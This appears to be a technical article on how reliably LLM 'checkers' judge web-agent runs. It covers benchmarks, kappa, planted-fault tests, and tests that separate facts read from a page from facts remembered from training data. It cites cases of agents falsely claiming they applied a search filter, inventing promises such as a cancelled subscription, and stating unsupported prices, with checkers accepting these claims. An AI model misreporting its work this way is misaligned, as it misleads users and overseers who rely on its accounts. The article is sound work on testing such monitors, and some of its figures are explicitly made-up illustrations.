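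For the claim-by-claim check, the checker first writes out the claim, "the paper reports a 6.2% improvement in CIDEr". It selects the screenshot of the abstract and transcribes the relevant line, including "+2.8% in CIDEr", without seeing the claim. It then compares the two values and finds the error. A search for the word "CIDEr" would have missed the error, as would a comparison that checked only whether the paper reports an improvement.

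Before calling the claim a contradiction, the checker must confirm that both figures describe the same comparison. A paper can correctly report a gain of 2.8% over one earlier model and 6.2% over another. The agent didn't say which earlier model its figure refers to, so the checker should also search the other observations for 6.2%. If the checker finds that figure attached to another comparison, the agent may have picked the wrong result or failed to name the earlier model. If the checker doesn't find it, the claim fails, whether it is labeled a contradiction or a fabrication.

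The saved result would contain the claim, the transcribed line, the verdict, and the line's position in the screenshot, so a person could confirm the error in a few seconds.

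## How reliable the checker is

A checker can wrongly pass or wrongly fail what it checks. Nearly all published error rates are for verdicts on whole runs, because human annotators have labeled runs rather than single facts. These rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often a checker misjudges a single fact.

### Error rates and kappa

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the checker passes. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails. Human annotators decide which runs failed and which succeeded. Suppose they have labeled 100 runs, and a checker then judges the same runs:

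| | People say it succeeded | People say it failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Checker fails it | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The checker passed 8 of the 80 failed runs, so its false positive rate is 10%. It rejected 5 of the 20 successful runs, so its false negative rate is 25%. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 87 of the 100 runs.

That 87% is flattering, because most of the runs failed. A checker that failed every run without looking would agree with the annotators 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

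kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators passed 20% of the runs and the checker passed 23%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the runs and both would fail 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6%, so they would agree on 66.2% by chance. Their observed agreement was 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and a checker that failed every run would get 0.

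Precision, the share of passes that are right, depends on how good the agent is as well as on the checker, so the error rates alone don't show how far to trust a pass. In the table, 20 of the 100 runs succeeded, and 8 of the 23 passes are wrong (35%), even though the false positive rate is only 10%. If 80 runs had succeeded, the same error rates would give 60 correct passes and 2 wrong ones.

### AgentRewardBench

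*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early large test of checkers for web agents, compared 12 checkers with expert labels on 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Its main measure was precision. The best checker, which gave GPT-4o the accessibility tree of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. When two experts labeled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

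The scoring scripts that came with the tasks had the opposite problem. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named it. An exact-match check on extracted prices would likewise reject "$30.00" if the reference answer was "$30".

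Giving the checker more input didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% when it was also given the accessibility tree. GPT-4o mini is now old, and more recent checkers do considerably better.

### Better designs and better models

Rosset and colleagues compared three checkers on 140 runs by Fara-7B, which their own experts had labeled for whether the agent achieved the user's goal. WebVoyager's judge, which gives a model the agent's answer and up to 30 screenshots at once, passed 45% of the failed runs and rejected 24% of the successful ones. WebJudge, which selects screenshots and doesn't use the answer, passed 22% of the failed runs and rejected 33% of the successful ones. The Universal Verifier passed only 1% of the failed runs but rejected 32% of the successful ones.

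The paper attributes this advantage to the checker's design rather than its model. But the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2, while the other two used older models. Rosset and colleagues reran the other two with GPT-5.2, and in a separate experiment they ran the Universal Verifier on older models. Together, the results allow a fairer comparison:

| Checker | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
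|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 removed most of the gap in false positives, but it also made the judge reject many more successful runs, so kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. WebJudge became so strict with GPT-5.2 that its kappa fell. The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa with every model, about 0.2 above WebVoyager's judge with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier's design therefore improves overall agreement, but its near-zero false positive rate also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it passed more than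 a third of the failed runs.

Even the 1% false positive rate is probably too low. The researchers developed the checker over 32 experiments, measuring its agreement with the labels on these same 140 runs. The published rates also imply that only about 59 of the runs had failed, and a checker that passed none of 59 failed runs could still have an underlying false positive rate of around 5%. On 106 other runs, the Universal Verifier's false positive rate was 8%.

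An agent's measured success rate can vary greatly with the checker. On the WebVoyager tasks, GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates are probably somewhere in between, because the Universal Verifier also marks many successful runs as failures.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found less benefit from elaborate designs. They ran six checking methods on five models, using 931 labeled runs by agents that operate phones. One simple method gives a model the task, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots. It reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash and was the best method with three of the five models.

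Across all 30 combinations of method and model, the method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model explained 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the method explained 11% and the model 49%. A poor method can evidently limit a good model's accuracy, but among the other methods tested, the choice of model mattered more. The test didn't include the Universal Verifier, so these results don't contradict the comparison above.

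Evenly spaced screenshots are riskier for checking facts because, when a run is long, they could miss the only screen that showed a price. The simple method also shrinks each screenshot to at most 600 pixels on its longer side, which may be enough to tell whether an agent sent a message but not to read small print. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 larger screenshots and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones.

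### Labels from people who had seen the verdict

Outside annotators labeled the other 106 runs, with two annotators for each run and a third to break ties. The Universal Verifier's kappa against their labels was 0.58, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their checker agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

However, the annotators judged every run twice. They first worked without the checker's output, then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 comes from the second round. Against the blind labels from the first round, the checker's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. Even the blind labels weren't fully independent of the checker, because the annotators could see the criteria it had written for each task.

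Most of the disagreement was over runs that the annotators had passed. The checker marked 62% of those runs as failures. After reading its reasoning, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. In 33 cases the new verdict agreed with the checker's, and 31 of those changed from success to failure.

The annotators may have missed real errors, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. Some certainly missed errors. In one run, the agent found the names of Brooklyn neighborhood maps on the transit authority's website but never gave the list to the user, and an annotator initially gave it credit. Still, people who have just read a checker's argument can't provide an independent test of it. A better test would show the disputed runs to new annotators, with an argument for each verdict and no indication of which one the checker wrote.

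Blind expert labels also contain mistakes. One of Rosset and colleagues' experts reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labeled successful, and judged that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. A measured false positive rate of 1% is not reliable if more than 1% of the labels are wrong.

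### Agreement bias

When checkers pass a failed run, they have often accepted the agent's account of it. In one AgentRewardBench run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the checker repeated this. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the checker repeated the claim.

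Hiding the agent's commentary from the checker isn't enough to make the checker reliable. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave checkers the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs, without the agents' commentary. The tasks involved simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, as well as desktop programs. The checkers still approved too many failed runs, often with reasoning that explained the flaws away, a tendency the paper calls agreement bias.

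In a typical case, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of some kind. It searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart. It never sorted the results by price or completed the purchase, but the checker passed the run. In a more extreme case, a checker approved an answer that nothing in the run supported.

Several common remedies did little. Taking a majority vote of several verdicts barely helped, because a single verdict was right only 48% of the time on failed runs from the simulated websites. Using a checker from a different model family than the agent's didn't remove the bias either. The checker caught 36% of failed runs when asked for a plain pass or fail, compared with 47% when it could also choose "partial success". Extended reasoning raised that to 55%.

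Andrade and colleagues propose checking in two stages. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would involve. It then uses that description to judge the actual run. For the shopping task, the description would include comparing prices, so the missing step is harder to overlook.

| Model | Failed runs caught, one step | Failed runs caught, two steps | Successful runs passed, one step | Successful runs passed, two steps |
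|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The method cut GPT-4.1 Mini's false positive rate from 60% to 35%, and GPT-5's from 22% to 13%. GPT-4.1 Mini, the weaker model, improved more but still judged over a third of the failed runs successful.

Some of the lost passes were lucky successes. An agent might buy the first search result without comparing prices, and the benchmark's script would pass it because that product happened to be the cheapest. Rejecting such a run is correct when checking the claim "this is the cheapest", because the agent didn't see enough to know, but it may be unfair if the only question is whether the user got the right product.

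For an extracted fact, the model could use the first step to write the kind of evidence list that Nam and colleagues had people prepare. The list shouldn't contain expected values, because the model may write down the museum's price as $25 from its training data and then judge the screenshots against that.

### Gaps filled from background knowledge

Even when a checker isn't asked to predict a value, it may accept a claim that no screenshot shows because the claim matches its training data. People do this too. The annotator who first gave credit for the unsupported UPS services later described "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

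Comparing a checker with annotators can hide cases where it accepts plausible but unsupported claims. If the annotators accept the same claims, the agreement raises kappa. A checker may also share training data with the agent, so it may accept a price both have memorized even if the page doesn't show it.

Tuning a checker to agree with people about task success can make it more likely to excuse facts that came from training data. The Universal Verifier's standard is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and its designers assume this user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6. During development, the checker failed runs over small matters, such as an agent's unsupported inference that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. One designer responded with a general rule separating nitpicks from critical failures. An AI agent that later continued the tuning listed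 "common knowledge inferences" among the things that always count as nitpicks.

That may be reasonable for deciding whether a user got what they wanted, but a check on extracted facts is partly meant to catch statements the agent inferred from common knowledge. A checker with a high kappa for task success could therefore judge support poorly unless someone rewrites those rules.

### Planting faults in correct runs

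Researchers who plant an error in a correct run know it is there, so they don't have to rely on human labels, which can be wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built such a test using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each request correctly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case on, and replies. A program then copies the run and plants one fault at a known step, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check or an invented promise in the reply. The test has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

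The main measure compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A checker that flags 80% of the faulty runs has zero paired discrimination if it also flags 80% of the clean originals, because it hasn't distinguished between the two.

In the experiment, one checker, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault don't change the reply, so the checker's input for these was the same as for the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. Without the clean runs for comparison, those rates would look like partial success. A checker built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged every clean run and 99% of all faulty runs.

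When the Qwen model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, though, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in 20 contained a fault, about 40% of the checker's flags would be false.

The invented promises are the closest match to a fact invented by a web agent, and the same step-by-step checker missed 41 of the 50. One reply ended by saying that the agent had also canceled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appeared in the run. The checker found that all six steps followed the procedure, and it passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of the 41 misses, the checker mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it.

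Nearly all of the checker's few successes came from one of the four invented sentences the program could choose from. It caught that sentence, an apology with a voucher, 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. If the test had used only the voucher sentence, the checker would have seemed excellent at finding invented promises.

Mohammadi also tested the effect of the checker's instructions separately from the evidence it saw. When the checker saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, paired discrimination on the four fault types that don't change the reply fell from 1.00 to 0.69. So a checker can miss a fault even when it has the right evidence, because its instructions don't tell it to look there.

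These rates come from a text-only setting and two small models, so they don't show how often a checker for web agents would fail. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When the Qwen model ran the support desk itself for 60 requests, a rule-based check found 13 in which the agent stopped too early, and no other problems. The step-by-step checker flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

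### A paired test for extracted facts

The same method works for extracted facts if the test changes only the saved record of a run. The checker then has to run again, but the agent doesn't.

1. Collect claims that people have confirmed against the screenshots, such as "an adult ticket costs $30".
2. Copy each record and make one change that leaves the claim unsupported.
3. Note whether the change reaches the checker's input.
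4. Run the checker on the original and the changed copy with the same settings.
5. Compare the two flag rates separately for each type of change.

Step 3 matters because some checkers never receive the altered part. For example, WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so changing the price there can't affect its verdict. A checker that filters screenshots may discard the changed one.

The changes can imitate the errors web agents make. Suppose the museum's page lists an adult price of $30 on weekdays and $34 at weekends, and a senior price of $22. Suppose also that the adult price used to be $25.

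| Change to the record | Error it imitates | What it suggests if the checker passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim says $22 | Taking the senior price | The checker looks for the number and ignores its label |
| The claim says $30 at weekends | Losing a condition | The checker ignores the dates |
| The claim says $28, which is nowhere in the record | Inventing a price | The checker hardly compares values |
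| The claim says $25, which is nowhere in the record | Remembering the old price | The checker may remember the old price too |
| The answer also says that parking is free | Adding an invented fact | The checker covers only what the task asked for |
| The claim still says $30, but no observation shows a price | Answering correctly from memory | The checker fills the gap from its own knowledge |

The $25 and $28 changes work best as a pair, because neither price is on the page. If the checker passes $25 more often than $28, its training data are probably affecting its verdicts. The checker's closed-book answers can help in choosing the prices, since the test only works with a price it remembers.

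In the last row, the claim is true and only the evidence is missing. This row is the most direct test for the UPS error. The test has to remove the price from the page text, the accessibility tree and the screenshots. Replacing a screenshot with a real one of another part of the page is better than covering the price with a blank patch, which the checker might notice.

When a claim is changed, it has to be changed throughout the record. If the final answer contains $22 but the agent's notes still contain $30, the checker can find the inconsistency without looking at the page. Mohammadi's test had a similar weakness in 75 of its faulty runs, where the agent refunded the wrong amount but still gave the right one in its reply. This mismatch was a second clue for any checker that read the steps.

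Results for 100 pairs of each type might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Change | Changed copies flagged | Originals flagged | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22, the senior price | 90% | 6% | 84 |
| $28, an invented price | 95% | 6% | 89 |
| $25, the old price | 80% | 6% | 74 |
| $30, with the price removed from the record | 35% | 6% | 29 |

This checker catches 75% of the planted errors overall and compares values fairly well, but it usually passes a true claim even when the evidence for it is missing, which is a serious weakness. The gap between $25 and $28 also suggests that it sometimes relies on a price from its training data. Each type of change should use many pages and wordings, so that one easy example can't dominate the result as the voucher sentence did.

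The test is worth repeating whenever the checker's model or software changes. Mohammadi reran the reply-only checker two months later with the same prompt and model, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its flag rates on the four types of fault that don't change the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although it was no better or worse at telling faulty runs from clean ones. Results can also vary when nothing changes. The Universal Verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, so a small improvement in a single run may be noise.

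## Testing whether a correct fact came from the page or from memory

If the museum still charges the $25 that the model remembers from training, even a perfect checker can't tell whether the model read the correct price on the page or remembered it. To find out, we need a case where reading and remembering lead to different behavior.

Five tests create or find such a situation. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

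| Test | What it takes | Result that points to memory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | A few model calls per fact | The model gives the right value without the page | Whether the agent used what it knew |
| Order of appearance | A search of the saved trajectory | The agent stated the value before any observation showed it | Every value it stated after seeing the page |
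| Removing the evidence | A new run without the value | The agent still gives the value | What the agent relied on when the value was there |
| Editing the page | A new run on a changed copy | The agent gives the original value | Whether it read the new value and rejected it |
| Fresh facts | New questions with verified answers | The agent does much worse than on older facts | What the agent does with facts it knows |

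### Closed-book answers

It's worth asking the closed-book question, with no page and no tools, several times and in different words, because a model may answer $25 once and $22 the next time. If $25 never comes up, the agent probably didn't remember it. If it does, the agent could have remembered it or read it.

A right answer may also be a guess, since $25 is an ordinary price for a museum. A rough check is to ask the model about a few invented museums. If it answers $25 for those too, its answer for the real museum is weak evidence that it remembers the price.

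Models can answer many supposedly hard search questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied search agents, which use a text search engine instead of operating a browser. It tested six models without tools on questions from four benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to require long browsing, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right. The average across all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

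These scores are generous because a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right, and the models were prompted to make their best guess when unsure. Still, the results show that a model can score high on a search benchmark without searching.

The result also depends heavily on the model. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BrowseComp in a single turn, without access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. The same questions may therefore test searching in one model and partly test memory in another, so the closed-book answers need to come from the exact model that runs the agent.

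Pang and colleagues call it "internal leakage" when a model has memorized benchmark-specific information during training. They also looked for external leakage, in which an agent finds the benchmark's answers on the web during a run, for example in a public copy of the dataset. The five search agents they tested showed signs of external leakage in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs. When the researchers blocked the sources, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3% for Agents-A1, which had the most leaks, and by 0.1 to 2.7 points for the other four.

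An answer copied from a leaked dataset comes from a page, so a test for memory won't flag it. To catch it, someone has to look through the URLs the agent visited.

A model can also know a fact without using that knowledge to answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested models that answer questions from a few retrieved passages and cite them. They altered a value in the passages and checked which value the model gave. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

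The test can also miss remembered facts. Qwen2.5-7B failed to produce 205 values without passages, but when it was given passages with altered values, it still gave the original value in about six of those cases. Perhaps the passages helped it recall values that it couldn't recall from the question alone. The share of answers from memory was 13.2% for facts the model could produce without passages and 2.9% for the others, so a correct closed-book answer makes memory a considerably more likely source, but it can't prove where any single answer came from.

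### Order of appearance

The next test needs no new runs if the harness saved the trajectory. The evaluator searches the trajectory for values that the agent stated before the model received them, such as a price noted before the ticket page loaded.

The search has to cover everything the model received, including the task and the short extracts that search engines show under each result. The agent often sees a price in these extracts before it opens the page. The agent's output includes the text it types, so if it enters "museum adult ticket $25" into a search box, it already had a price before it saw the results of that search.

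Fan and colleagues similarly traced whether the key information in each search query first appeared in retrieved text or in the model's own reasoning. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries originated in the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the runs.

They conclude that agents mostly search for support for ideas they already have. That may be right, but the tracing only shows where the search terms came from, and the share of final answers that came from memory could be much lower or higher. BrowseComp questions describe something obscure through indirect clues, and a person would also solve them by thinking of candidates and looking them up. A model can also infer a name from several retrieved clues when none of them contains it.

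The researchers also checked whether evidence from a retrieved document that supported the answer appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. For the four models they report, it did so only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. A screenshot that shows the right price is therefore poor evidence that the agent used it.

Checking whether a fact appears in the model's output before the page loads can reveal that the model remembered it, but can't rule that out. A model may have known a price from the start and written it down only after the page loaded. Most extraction steps come after the relevant page appears, so this test will leave most facts undecided.

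### Removing the evidence

The next test is to rerun the extraction with the price removed from everything the model receives. It's best to leave the word "Adults" in place, so that an agent relying on the page has a reason to report that the price is missing. If the agent still answers $25, it must have remembered or guessed the price, or found it elsewhere.

Models sometimes answer from memory even when they are given retrieved documents. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) describes tests in which models were told not to answer if the documents didn't contain the answer. Base models, which haven't had further training to follow instructions, frequently gave the correct answer anyway. *MemoReason* (2026) compares factual documents with fictitious versions, for which memory is no help. When the evidence was missing, models seemed a little more likely to answer in the factual version, but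 the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Fan and colleagues removed evidence on a larger scale. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents for each question, and deleted every document that supported the right answer. They kept irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help answer the question. The agents could search as usual. Each score is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

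| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search engine than with no tools at all. Fan and colleagues attribute this to what they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. They argue that agents produce an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, so they struggle to proceed when they find no confirmation.

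The problem with this reading is that removing documents doesn't change what a model remembers, so an agent that relied on memory should have scored about 26% in both conditions. These agents must have failed to answer many questions that they could have answered correctly from memory.

The hard negatives are another possible explanation for the drop. An agent that takes a plausible but wrong name from one of these documents is trusting retrieved text too much, which is close to the opposite of relying on memory. The researchers mention that such documents can lead agents away from correct answers, but they still count the drop as evidence of dependence on memory.

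Different instructions may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to an answer and guess if necessary, while the default prompt for search agents called for cross-checked evidence and discouraged unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the answer but found no supporting evidence might have declined to give it. Declining would be good behavior in an agent collecting facts, but it would have counted as a wrong answer.

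Two more runs could help separate these explanations. In one, the search engine would return only irrelevant documents, and in the other it would return nothing. Both would use the same instructions about guessing. If accuracy recovered, the hard negatives would probably be the cause of the earlier drop. The researchers could also count how many of the wrong answers appear in the hard negatives.

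Removing a fact from a web page has a more basic limit, because it doesn't show whether the agent used the page when the fact was there. An agent may read a $25 price when it is on the page and rely on memory only when the price is missing.

Abbas and colleagues removed a passage, measured how far the probability of the answer fell, and tested whether the size of the fall could separate remembered answers from read ones. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen remembered answer as more likely to come from memory than a randomly chosen read one. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Removing single passages scored 0.54 to 0.67 on six models, and removing all of them scored 0.62 to 0.75. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, removing a passage has little effect, whichever source the model used.

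### Editing the page

An edited-page test makes the page differ from what the agent remembers. Someone changes the museum's price from $25 to $28 on a copy of the page and runs the extraction again. An agent that reads the page should report $28, and one that relies on memory should report $25.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the method for models that answer questions from text passages. For a web agent, it could go as follows:

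1. Choose facts that the agent reported correctly and that the page supports. Leave out any whose value appears in the task, since the agent could copy it from there.
2. Get the model's closed-book answer for each fact.
3. On a copy of the page, change the value everywhere the model could find it.
4. Run the extraction on the changed copy and on an unchanged one, with the same model, prompt and settings.
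5. Sort the answers from the changed copy into those that follow the edit, those that keep the original value, and those that do neither.
6. Calculate the memorization ratio, both for all the facts and for those the model knew closed-book.

It's easiest to start from the saved input of the extraction step, much as *MIRAGE-Bench* freezes an agent before a risky action. The test then takes about two model calls per fact, and the agent can't visit another site that still lists $25. The unchanged copy shows how often the agent fails to report $25 even without an alteration. If it often answers $22 there, it has trouble reading the page, regardless of what it remembers.

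The memorization ratio is the share of decided answers that keep the original value:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + edited answers)

Suppose a researcher edits 100 pages, and the model knew the original fact for 40 of them. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pages | Follow the edit | Keep the original | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
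| Model knew the fact | 32 | 7 | 1 | 7/39 = 18% |
| Model didn't know the fact | 56 | 0 | 4 | 0/56 = 0% |
| All | 88 | 7 | 5 | 7/95 = 7.4% |

The overall ratio of 7.4% applies only to this collection of pages. Adding pages about obscure shops would lower it without any change in the agent, because a model can't keep a value it never knew. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the ratio can be low simply because the model doesn't know the original answer.

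The 18% figure is a better guide to what the agent does when it has a choice. But it rests on only 39 pages, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 33%. A researcher who wants a precise estimate should use the closed-book answers to find more facts the model knows before editing any pages.

The five answers in the "neither" column also need checking, because they might be misreadings, refusals, or replies that mention both prices. Abbas and colleagues had to discard 19% to 24% of their cases for such reasons, and a share that large could hide a real difference.

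### Choosing a believable value

An agent that sees an adult ticket for $2,500 may reasonably conclude that the page is wrong. If it then reports $25, the test counts the answer as coming from memory, even though the agent read the page and rejected the price.

Longpre and colleagues found that this effect was strong when they replaced an answer with one of the wrong type. When they replaced a number with text, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training questions. Models also kept original numbers and dates more often than names of people, places and organizations. Those models are old, but tests that replace prices could run into the same problem.

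Abbas and colleagues tested the effect on dates by varying how far the new date was from the true one. The table gives the share of decided answers that kept the original date.

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For the smaller model, memory appeared more than three times as common with the most distant dates as with the closest ones. The results for small changes are more relevant to web pages, where prices usually move by a few dollars. But the new value shouldn't be too close to the original, because an agent that reports $25 when the edited page shows $26 may have misread a blurred digit. The new price should also differ from every other price on the page and from any price the museum used to charge.

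Some models' answers question the edited fact. In one case, the passages gave 2029 as the year the television series *Jersey Shore* ended. Qwen2.5-14B answered with a date in 2029 but added that the dates seemed too high and might be a mistake. About a quarter of its cases included such an objection, compared with less than 1% for the other models. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as following the passage. Excluding them would have raised the model's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%, so anyone reporting the ratio should explain how they counted objections.

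### Finding every copy of the old value

If the original price remains anywhere in the model's input, an agent can read it there and seem to remember it. Abbas and colleagues made this mistake in the first version of their test, when they changed values in the passages' text but not in the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 could have taken it from the title rather than from memory.

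Changing the titles as well, and dropping cases where the value appeared in the question, reduced the apparent use of memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models leaned toward the original answer when researchers edited only some of the passages. Even with every passage edited, 2–15% of answers came from memory.

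A web page has more hiding places than a passage. The old price may be in:

- the page title, or the description that search engines show
- HTML attributes and blocks of data that visitors don't see
- the labels in the accessibility tree
- text inside an image, such as a banner
- notes, page summaries and earlier screenshots in the model's input
- other figures that imply it, such as $50 for two adults

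If the agent uses screenshots, the researcher can edit the HTML, open the edited copy in a browser and take new screenshots. A search for "25" in everything the harness is about to send will then catch most remaining copies of the original number. The search should include other spellings, such as "twenty-five", and someone should check the images.

If the search also finds an unrelated 25, such as the price of a mug, it's simplest to leave the page out or change that value too.

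### What edited passages have revealed

With these corrections, Abbas and colleagues found that memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of decided answers, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, so size isn't the only factor. Adding four sample answers to a prompt that had none raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

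Larger models retain more facts from training, so the rates could be higher for the models that run today's web agents. But larger models may also be better at following the page, and the researchers didn't test any. They used a handful of text passages and tested mostly dates, with no screenshots, clicking or notes.

Even a perfect edited-page test only shows what the agent does when the page conflicts with its memory, and on the original page the two agreed. An agent that barely looks at a familiar price may look more closely when the price seems odd, in which case the test underestimates its use of memory. If the agent normally reads the page but distrusts surprising values, the test overestimates it. A low memorization ratio is still good evidence that the agent will notice when a price changes, which is usually the practical reason for running the test.

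### Facts newer than the training data

A model's training data can't include events that happened after the data was collected. If a museum opened a new wing last week and the agent correctly reports the wing's opening hours, it either read them or guessed.

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions, on this principle. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software security flaws. The researchers removed widely reported events, because later rounds of training can quickly add these to a model. Reviewers also searched for older pages with the same information and dropped any question that didn't need a recent source.

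Without tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25–40 points, but its individual scores show drops of 14 to 36 points. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, so the two sets are about equally hard for people.

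Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the agents no longer getting help from memory. That is probably a large part of the reason, since the models could answer so much of BrowseComp without tools. But recent and obscure pages may also be harder to find with the one search service the agents used, and the researchers acknowledge that another service could give different results.

The tested agents worked with search results and page text, without screenshots or clicking, and had to identify obscure things from scattered clues. An agent copying a price from a museum's website has less reason to guess. The scores therefore can't be used as an error rate for web agents.

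Fresh questions take a lot of work to write, and they stop being fresh once their answers appear in a model's training data. LiveBrowseComp came out in May 2026, and *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data, so that model may already have seen some of the facts. Running the closed-book test on each new model would show which questions it can't answer from memory.

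A web agent's own tasks can supply examples that take less work to prepare, such as this week's opening hours or the number of items in stock. Success on these shows that the agent can read the page when its training data doesn't supply an answer, but not that it does so when its training data already supplies one, as with the original $25.

Facts that have recently changed are more useful for telling whether an answer came from the page or from memory. If a museum raised its price from $25 to $30 after the model's training data ended, and the model answers $25 without seeing the page, the live page works like one edited to contradict the model's memory. The tester doesn't have to invent a believable price, and the agent will meet the same kind of conflict in use. It still takes some searching to find enough of these pages and to check that the old price doesn't appear somewhere on them.

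### Citations added after the answer

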